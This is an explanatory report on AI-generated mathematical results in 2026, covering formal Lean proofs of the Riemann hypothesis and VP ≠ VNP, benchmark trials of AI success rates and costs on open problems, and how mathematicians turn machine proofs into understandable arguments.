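Alpöge did not publish a paper. He released 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, with the hypothesis as one of five final theorems. The other four concern the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Wider families of L-functions remain outside it. The statement of the main theorem was already in Mathlib and takes three lines:

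```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ), riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In Lean, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because zeta is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

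One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof. Two tools confirmed that its theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel then accepted the export, as did several checkers written in other programming languages, which were a sensible precaution after July's kernel bug. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

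*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled and passed when replayed through the kernel, and the independent checker nanoda found no error in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the five theorems depend. By 26 November, a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines had also passed six kernels.

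A critic named Nielsen argued that the files prove only a tautology, because a condition in the archive that is supposed to express a geometric fact is defined as `True`, so everything satisfies it. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, spent 52 hours building the archive and traced the 1,478,219 items that the theorem uses, directly or indirectly. Nielsen was right about the definition, and the theorem does depend on it.

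But a meaningless definition inside a proof does not necessarily make the theorem false, though one in the theorem's statement would be fatal. Suppose a certificate for the number 5 has two entries, one that reads `True` and one that proves 5 = 2 + 3. A theorem that uses only the second entry is valid, even though the first is pointless. In the Riemann archive, Schiller found that the proof creates the trivial entry and passes it along, but found no place where the proof extracts anything from it. This audit does not certify the whole proof.

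The archive also let others test the theorem by deriving consequences from it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers combined the theorem with an older formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of n is less than about 1.781 · n · log log n for every n above 5,040. The combined proof passed the same comparison with an independent statement.

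On the day Alpöge's files appeared, Alessandro Masullo's long draft of a human proof of the generalized hypothesis also went online. Within hours, readers using several AI models had reported problems in it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet closed the problem, because its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. Meanwhile, Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater on 1 December to hear Thorne explain the proof.

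### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture comparing how much computation is needed to calculate two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid, both are sums of n! products, and the only difference is that half of the determinant's products carry a minus sign.

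Those minus signs make the determinant easy to compute. Subtracting one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so you can turn most of the grid into zeros before multiplying the remaining entries. For a 20 × 20 grid this takes a few thousand steps, while the full sum has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The same operation can change the permanent. A 2 × 2 grid of ones has permanent 2, but subtracting the first row from the second turns the second row into zeros and reduces the permanent to 0.

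Leslie Valiant made the question precise in the 1970s by counting additions and multiplications. The class VP contains, roughly, the families of polynomials, such as the determinant, that you can compute with a number of operations that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. VNP is a wider class, and the permanent is among its hardest members. Proving VP ≠ VNP over the ordinary numbers therefore means showing that no fixed power of n is enough operations to compute the permanent. One of OpenAI's ten results in August showed that computing the permanent with formulas, which cannot reuse intermediate results, takes at least on the order of n⁴/log n operations. The November theorem rules out every fixed power of n, even when reuse is allowed.

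Aaronson (2026) reported the two proofs, both with Lean versions, as they came out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Fortnow, also a complexity theorist, called the theorem the most important complexity result of the year "for now" in the post *VP ≠ VNP*. Two companies proved the same theorem within a day of each other, which suggests that strong models in general could solve the problem by then. This evidence is weaker if either company knew that the other was working on it.

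### What the solutions have in common

Most of these solutions combine existing tools that few people had reason to use together. The unit-distance construction applies number theory from the 1960s to plane geometry. The Riemann proof combines Stepanov's method with theta lifts, and Baiying Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a version in ordinary prose that relies only on published results. Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem was the starting point for one of OpenAI's ten results, recognized the early steps. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Yuen guessed that the later steps used tricks that specialists in neighboring fields probably collectively knew.

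Several of the solutions are counterexamples to statements that most experts had believed, or at least had spent their time trying to prove. A person might spend years trying to refute a famous conjecture, but little is lost if a model tries and fails. Checking a counterexample can also be quick, as it was with the Jacobian map, although the unit-distance argument needed careful reading.

Other answers required calculations so long that few people would attempt them. Alpöge tried to write the Riemann proof in prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he did not publish it. The later short versions show that much of that length was unnecessary, but the search had to work through it first.

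These features describe only problems that the systems solved, so they cannot show that such methods will work on the next one. P versus NP is the obvious test, and experts disagree about how close a solution is. Mowshowitz noted that within a week of the Riemann announcement, the betting-market price for a resolution before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50%, which he thought was an overreaction. On 25 November Aaronson wrote of feeling "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. He based this on the speed of recent results, which include VP ≠ VNP, the closest related problem solved so far. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he sees no good approach to proving it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

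## How often do the systems succeed, and at what cost?

A list of solved problems leaves out the problems the systems tried and failed to solve, so it doesn't show how often they succeed. Suppose two systems have each solved ten open problems, one after trying 20 and the other after trying 4,000. Their success rates are 50% and 0.25%.

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao pointed out that people announce successes but not failures. They also often leave unclear how much money, human guidance and earlier literature went into a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". AI companies have produced the most impressive results but, according to Epoch AI, have disclosed little about the experiments behind them. Jiang and colleagues point out that a success rate can't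 be calculated even from OpenAI's October release, which has 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, because the company selected and combined the outputs it published.

Several groups have run trials that supply the missing number. They fixed the problems in advance and reported on all of them.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, its agent that writes, checks and revises prose proofs, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, traced what became of the answers:

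| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

About two thirds of the 200 answers were wrong, although Aletheia's verifier had passed all of them.

Another 50 were correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Some came from errors in the website's wording, or in Erdős's own papers, that made a problem too easy. Most came from terms with more than one meaning. Mathematicians use "convolution" for several operations, for example, and the team had not told Aletheia which conventions the site follows.

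Eight of the remaining 13 answers were not new. In five cases Aletheia found a published solution. In the other three it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature, once as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had answered a question Erdős posed.

The last five answers settle two problems completely and parts of three others. The team counted as many as nine new solutions before it finished searching the literature, and Liu counts only four. The team's experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper on its own, although the one on problem 1051 grew into a paper with human collaborators.

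Five out of 700 is 0.7%. Jiang and colleagues warn against quoting 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because that figure counts finding old solutions as well as solving problems, and some of the 700 were never really open. The 0.7% could also be slightly too low, since the team did not grade the 488 attempts that the verifier did not pass.

The trial also took people's time. The longest step was checking whether somebody had already published a solution and whether it addressed the intended problem.

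### Ten questions with hidden answers

First Proof is a series of tests built from questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not yet published. Systems cannot look up the answers, and the organizers know each question has one. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten such questions in February and kept the answers encrypted until the 13th.

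OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model that was still in training. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) rates at least five of the model's proofs as probably correct. OpenAI had at first also believed its proof for problem 2, but withdrew that claim after the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Its staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. Google DeepMind reported that Aletheia, working without human help, solved six of the ten according to most of the experts it consulted, though they disagreed about one of the six.

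This round had no formal grading. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organizers found some solutions almost impossible to check. They also could not always tell how much of the work people had done.

For the next round, in May and June, the organizers therefore ran the systems themselves. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each system received ten questions at once and had 24 hours to answer them without further help, using only publicly available models. Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees for each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections that the referee would trust a specialist to make without checking them again.

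At least one of the four systems passed on seven of the ten questions. ProofCouncil, a harness by a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), it submitted nothing on another question because of repeated timeouts at OpenAI, whose model it mainly used. No system made real progress on Larry Guth's question about how maps between four-dimensional boxes stretch surfaces. The referees often found that the solutions gave great detail on routine steps and too little on the hardest ones.

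An answer could pass without being complete. One question was for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/2 and for p = 2/k, where k is any whole number from 6 upwards, and found counterexamples for every other p between 1/3 and 1. The referees passed this with minor revisions, although it leaves most small values of p undecided. The contributors' own proof is also incomplete, since it covers only p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

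The four systems differed greatly in price. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per question, cost $117 for the whole set. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 for nine questions, and a harness from UCLA cost $4,799 for ten. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve on the model inside it, but at substantial expense.

The June test was restricted to public models, so its scores probably understate what the companies could do. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, notes that in February the companies' internal efforts had done far better than their public models.

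In the third round, whose results appeared in October, five systems worked under the same time limit. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the number of correct answers:

- ProofCouncil had 9.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 7.
- MerLean had 4.
- Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, had 3 and declined to answer five questions.
- Humanize, which uses an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), had none.

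ProofCouncil's score rose from six to nine out of ten, which suggests progress, but the questions were different, and one easier question could account for ten percentage points of the increase.

### Questions that a program can grade

Expert referees are scarce, so two benchmarks use only problems whose answers a program can check. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, collected 113 problems under the name HorizonMath. Ten already have solutions and serve for calibration, and the other 103 are open. Some ask for a construction that beats a record or has a required property. Others ask for an exact formula for a number that people know only as a decimal, such as an integral with the value 1.77425… GPT-5.4 Pro found a formula for it:

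Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

Here Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits.

GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, scored highest, solving 13 of 113 problems. Seven of those were calibration problems, so it solved 6 of the 103 open ones, or 5.8%. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three of those six, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved no open problems. Experts verified all six solutions.

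A model can match a decimal without finding a formula, for example by computing the number or copying in its digits. Wang and colleagues use a language model to screen for such answers. The screen rejected 50 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so without it the scores would have been much too high.

The other benchmark is FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four runs at each problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run, and a mathematician confirms any solution that the checking program accepts. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, which would limit even a perfect system to a score of 60% to 90%.

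The record of changes on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page shows how much a score can depend on the rules for assigning credit. In August, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix of order 668, which three people had built with Claude. The same month, it credited people with solving the problem of whether the solutions of some polynomial with rational coefficients have the symmetry group M₂₃, although one of the solvers had said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. In September, Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

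The list of problems has changed as well. The first problem AI solved came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it and failed. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian planned to publish the solution. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it was not notable enough. It removed two others because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

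### What one solution costs

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, accepts only proofs and disproofs in Lean. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open problems on his site for their interest and difficulty. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two. OpenAI's older models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

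These figures are enough to work out a price. If each attempt costs c dollars and a share h of the attempts succeeds, then N attempts cost c × N dollars and solve h × N problems. The cost per solved problem is therefore c/h. For GPT-6 Astra,

$300 ÷ (2/68) = $10,200

The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, an average of about $230, but the cost per solved problem is more than forty times higher when failed attempts are included. OpenAI's figure of about $200 for each of its ten August results also leaves out failures.

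The $10,200 is a rough estimate because it is based on just two successes, and it also depends on the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software calculated its spending using the prices of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget. With the extra money, Astra solved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it in the score.

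That third conjecture, problem 1 on the site, dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which different selections of numbers always have different totals. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has the same property, but its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

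Adamczewski and Bloom then gave the model more attempts, some with larger budgets. Altogether it solved five of the 68 conjectures at a cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
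| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

The chance of success therefore varied widely between problems. Every attempt on Problem 74 succeeded, while 172 attempts on 56 other problems produced nothing. An average success rate describes neither case, and the formula c/h gives the price for a typical problem on the list, not for any particular one. A second or third attempt was worth the money on problems 548 and 571, but more attempts at these budgets would probably have been wasted on most of the rest.

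Requiring a Lean proof also lowers the score, because a model with a correct argument may run out of money while rebuilding theorems that Mathlib lacks.

### A random sample of conjectures

Erdős problems and benchmark problems are not typical of what mathematicians wonder about. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 200 recent mathematics preprints that contained a conjecture and took one conjecture from each. They gave every conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, the unsolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unsolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro, with no mathematical hints in the prompts.

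The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, 70 of them counterexamples and 55 proofs. The median cost was $0.97 per conjecture in the first pass, $0.41 in the second and $1.71 in the third.

The success rate is certainly lower than 125 out of 200, but nobody knows by how much, because no experts checked the answers. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each one and accepted 84% of them, and such reviewers miss errors. Many of the accepted counterexamples also probably failed to address what the conjectures were meant to claim. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a network with a single point and no links. The conjectures were almost certainly meant to exclude such cases. In some responses, the model acknowledged that it had refuted the conjecture only as written, then proposed a corrected version that it had not refuted.

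In the first two passes, the reviewing model classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. The counterexamples from the last pass usually took more work. The trial suggests that many recent conjectures are easy to refute with counterexamples their authors had not looked for, and that some of these counterexamples do little to answer the question the authors had in mind.

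### The rates side by side

| Date | System | Kind of problem | Successes | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Aletheia | Erdős problems listed as open | 5 of 700 (0.7%) | Experts |
| February 2026 | OpenAI internal model | Unpublished research questions | At least 5 of 10 | OpenAI, with outside experts |
| February 2026 | Aletheia | The same ten questions | 6 of 10 | Experts consulted by Google DeepMind |
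| First half of 2026 | Google DeepMind's Lean agent | Erdős problems stated in Lean | 9 of 353 (2.5%) | Lean |
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | Unpublished research questions | 6 of 10 | Anonymous refereeing |
| Second half of 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Open problems in HorizonMath | 6 of 103 (5.8%) | Programs, then experts |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Difficult Erdős problems | 2 of 68 (3%) | Lean |
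| October 2026 | Three GPT models in turn | Random recent conjectures | About 105 of 200 (52%) | A language model |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished research questions | 7 of 10 | Expert refereeing |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | The same ten questions | 9 of 10 | Expert refereeing |

In this table, GPT-6 Astra scored 70% on the First Proof questions and 3% on the Erdős conjectures, only weeks apart. The difference reflects the tasks, not a change in the model. The First Proof questions all had short proofs that a mathematician had already found, and the model could answer in prose. The Erdős conjectures had been unsolved for decades, and the model had to write its answers in Lean.

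Success also means different things in different rows. Aletheia's five solutions had to be new, while a First Proof solution only had to be correct apart from small repairs, and a solution in the random sample only needed a model's approval. The First Proof scores are not strictly hit rates, because the people who posed the questions had already solved them, though no one else had.

The choice of problems raises or lowers the figures. First Proof's organizers tried their June candidates on several strong models beforehand. They dropped two questions whose answers followed quickly from published results, and those models had solved none of the ten they kept. Bloom looked for difficult problems. The Lean agent's 353 statements were the ones volunteers had already translated.

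A fair comparison of two systems needs the same problems, budget and judges. The June and October rounds of First Proof and the two FrontierMath benchmarks come closest to this, but they only allow comparisons between systems tested on the same set of problems.

### Why Erdős problems fall first

Many Erdős problems take one line to state and need no specialized vocabulary. One open problem is whether 4/n is always a sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x, where n and x are whole numbers and n is above 2, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. An agent can start testing cases immediately, and a person can translate the statement into Lean in a few lines. By contrast, several of the First Proof questions need a paragraph of definitions first.

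Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of these problems had also been forgotten until the website made them known. Feng and colleagues write of their own results that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions that Aletheia solved. But few experts had reason to spend an afternoon on each of several hundred forgotten problems, whereas an agent can try them all in a week.

Bloom names three exceptions to this among the Erdős problems that AI has solved. The unit distance problem and problems 146 and 183 were famous in their fields, and many papers had been written about them.

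Tao's wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems shows how varied that help has been. It stopped updating with data to 30 June 2026, and Jiang and colleagues counted the problems in each category:

| Category | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI with no significant human help, no similar earlier work found | 57 |
| AI with no significant human help, similar earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI with no significant human help, building on known work | 37 |
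| People and AI together | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |
| Formalization of a proof or result | 184 |

The categories overlap and include partial, incorrect and unverified results, so the numbers do not add up to a total of solved problems. The wiki also does not record how many problems people tried without success. When the wiki was newer, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" column, mostly by finding solutions that already existed.

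*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists papers that claim AI solutions to open problems and finds substantial overlap with the Erdős collection. It treats the list as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of solved problems.

Lean trials also depend on what Mathlib covers, because they can hardly include a field whose basic objects Mathlib does not yet define.

Mathematicians also publish more conjectures in some fields than in others. In the collection from which Jenne and colleagues drew their sample, most conjectures come from combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry. Partial differential equations, optimization, numerical analysis and probability each produced more papers than number theory or algebraic geometry, but fewer of the conjectures. A list of solved conjectures will therefore include fewer results from these four fields, even if AI is equally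 useful there.

First Proof chose its June questions for balance across fields. The one question on which every system failed completely was Guth's, in metric geometry. Since each field had only one question, the failure could be due to the difficulty of that question as easily as to the field.

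## What do the systems produce, and can people understand it?

In the trials, a program, a list of points and a formal proof each count as one solved problem, but people can learn much more from some of these than from others. In the autumn of 2026, several mathematicians began turning correct answers from AI systems into arguments that people can follow.

### Five kinds of output

Evolutionary code search produces programs. Here is AlphaEvolve's small Kakeya set, which contains a line in every direction, as a short Python function:

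```
def kakeya(p):    # p is a prime such as 5, 13 or 17
    g = (p - 1) // 4
    sq = {a*a % p for a in range(p)}
    return {(x, y, z) for x in range(p) for y in range(p) for z in range(p)
            if ((x*x + g + y + z) % p in sq and (x*x + g + y - z) % p in sq)
            or (x == 0 and (z == 0 or (y + z*z) % p in sq))}
```

The function returns 53 of the 125 points for p = 5 and 697 of the 2,197 points for p = 13. Because the rule is visible, a reader can try it on other primes and look for the reason it works.

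A list of coordinates reveals less about a construction. In the plane, six circles touching a central one could have centers at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.866), (−0.5, 0.866), (−1, 0), (−0.5, −0.866) and (0.5, −0.866), and most people would recognize a hexagon. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions takes 6,523 numbers to describe. A computer can confirm that no two spheres overlap, but the coordinates do not show why 593 fit or whether 594 would.

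Agents that work in prose produce manuscripts. One from Anthropic lists Claude as its author and opens with Riemann's 1859 memoir on the prime numbers. A note on the first page credits Claude with both the proof and the checking of it. The note names Jarred Sumner as the person who set the question and steered the work, and Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge as the people who answer for how the result is communicated.

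Companies sometimes publish a record of how a model reached a result. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of one Claude agent that worked for 3 hours and 34 minutes and made 53 tool calls. Another copy of Claude had told it to develop an idea for bounding the zeros of the zeta function that lie off the critical line. The agent found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. The transcript leaves out the model's thinking text, so readers can see that the agent changed its approach but only part of the reason.

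The fifth kind of output is a Lean library, a collection of definitions and theorems that build on one another. This miniature example concerns numbers that are sums of two squares:

```
def TwoSquares (n : ℤ) : Prop := ∃ a b : ℤ, n = a^2 + b^2

theorem five : TwoSquares 5 := ⟨1, 2, by norm_num⟩

theorem product {m n : ℤ} (hm : TwoSquares m) (hn : TwoSquares n) :
    TwoSquares (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, b, rfl⟩ := hm
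  obtain ⟨c, d, rfl⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a*c - b*d, a*d + b*c, by ring⟩

theorem twenty_five : TwoSquares (5 * 5) := product five five
```

The last theorem needs no new argument because it reuses the two before it. For its ten results in August, OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript and Lean files containing no `sorry` (Quartz, 2026). The Riemann archive is the extreme case, at about 17 million lines.

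### The release of 6 October

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company put its manuscripts in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

| The release in figures | |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 |
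| Families of results | 372 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Families that claim a full solution | 63% |
| Families that claim a special case | 27% |
| Families that consist of a counterexample | 78 (21%) |
| Manuscripts whose main result has a Lean proof | 300 of 719 (42%) |
| Summaries of the model's reasoning | 10 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 |

Most of the breakdown comes from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The count of Lean proofs, which excludes the three withdrawn manuscripts, comes from Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), a digest of a report in The Verge.

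OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost as much as a successful one, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis result is an exception, since OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for it.

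On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Other papers in the release also depend on one another. A 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the release. A mistake in either could invalidate the paper's result too.

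By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 more manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for frontier research. Four days is a short time to find errors in 722 papers, so these 17 cases are a minimum.

Some of the results are now much more secure. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis has a Lean proof with a nine-line statement, and it also follows from November's proof of the full hypothesis. Several mathematicians have found simpler proofs of the result on Landau–Siegel zeros. The main conclusions of the eleven preprints that Nie and colleagues reviewed with OSVerify also held, although each preprint contained a mistake. The manuscripts without a complete Lean proof still need careful readers. Leech and colleagues report that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the other manuscripts matched the original problems.

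The manuscripts are also hard to read. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem should tell readers which steps are new and which are well known. She complains that OpenAI leaves out proper attribution and splits 372 results across 719 files. A journal would send such a paper back for revision.

Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's outside advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases, and money for workshops on major AI results. It refused another of the advisers' requests, that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models nobody else can use. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that readers have to assess proofs from a system they cannot query.

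### Why a correct proof may teach little

Mathematicians have long treated a new proof as a sign that somebody understands something new. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, points out that this sign is no longer reliable once machines can produce proofs without that understanding. He proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned.

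An AI-generated proof can be hard to understand even when the idea behind it is good. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a ChatGPT proof for an Erdős problem that used a formula well known in neighboring fields, which nobody had thought to apply to the problem. According to a remark quoted in the article, the raw output was "actually quite poor", and an expert had to sift through it to understand it.

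The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easy to check but hard to understand. It is a map that sends three different points to the same point, although its Jacobian determinant is always −2. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why it looks like a "massive miracle". The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18, and 1,329 coefficients have to cancel for the determinant to be constant. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

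Tao makes the result seem much less miraculous by restating the problem. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant, so it is enough to find a map that sends some distant points to the same place but never two nearby ones. He builds such a map on a set in five-dimensional space, then uses polynomial changes of variable to turn that set into ordinary three-dimensional space.

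A cubic equation shows where the three points come from. Call the map's outputs A, B and C, and consider

A·t³ − (B/2)·t² + t − C/2 = 0

If the point (x, y, z) has these outputs, then t = x/(1 + xy) solves the equation. For the outputs (−1/4, 0, 0), the equation becomes −t³/4 + t = 0, with solutions 0, 2 and −2. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) give these values of t.

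Each unrepeated solution belongs to exactly one point. A cubic usually has three different solutions, so three points usually share the same outputs. If you move one of the points slightly, its solution also moves slightly and stays away from the other two, so nearby points never share outputs. The determinant is therefore never zero, which explains all 1,329 cancellations.

### From nine pages to three

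A real character of conductor q gives each prime the value +1, −1 or 0, depending on its remainder when divided by q. For q = 5, primes ending in 1 or 9 get +1 and primes ending in 3 or 7 get −1. In the long run, half of the primes get each sign. Each character has its own L-function, a relative of the zeta function. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number just below 1 where one of these functions equals zero. If one existed, most primes up to a large power of q would get −1.

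For decades, number theorists could not rule this out, and the possibility weakened their estimates for primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Such a zero would also have implied the twin prime conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

OpenAI's proof of 1 October takes nine pages. It relies on a fact about powers. For example, (1 + √2)³ is 7 + 5√2, which differs from 1 − √2 by 6 + 6√2, a multiple of 3. Up to multiples of 3, cubing has flipped the sign of √2. Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, outlines how the proof uses such flips:

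1. Take all numbers of the form n₁ + n₂√d + n₃√2 + n₄√(2d), where d depends on the character and each n runs from 0 to N − 1. There are N⁴ of them.
2. Build a large determinant from powers of each number and of two flipped versions of it, chosen so that the determinant is not zero.
3. For every odd prime p with value −1, the p-th power of a number equals one of its flipped versions, up to multiples of p. This makes the determinant divisible by a high power of p.
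4. If nearly all primes have value −1, the determinant is divisible by so much that it must be very large. A direct estimate of its size allows its logarithm to be only about 13/16 of what the divisibility requires, which is a contradiction.

Banks asked Claude for a report on the manuscript and an expanded draft, then worked through the draft line by line and rewrote much of it. The result is 19 pages long, more than twice the length of the original, because it includes every step. It also gives a numerical bound that the original lacks. For a character of conductor 10¹⁰, for instance, no real zero lies above about 0.99987.

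Ben Green of Oxford found a different formulation through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and stated that "no human originality is claimed". Tao called the formulation "particularly elegant". Jacob Pescador, Kevin Barreto and Roelof van Dijk then used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to adjust Green's version. Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened it to three pages. He said the proof became shorter because he was aiming for more elementary tools.

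*A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) replaces the determinant with a counting argument. There are more polynomials with small coefficients than possible patterns of remainders at the N⁴ points, so two of them must leave the same remainder at every point. At each point, their difference is a multiple of a huge number P but smaller than P in size, so it is zero. But a 1981 theorem shows that a nonzero polynomial with all these zeros must have degree at least ((N − 1)/3)^(4/3), and Kerr's polynomials have at most half that degree.

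Kerr, who had help from ChatGPT, told Quanta Magazine, "I generally won't read AI papers directly". He asks a model for the main idea, then tries to fill in the details himself and asks it questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. The model can explain a step wrongly, but a reader who fills in the details has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

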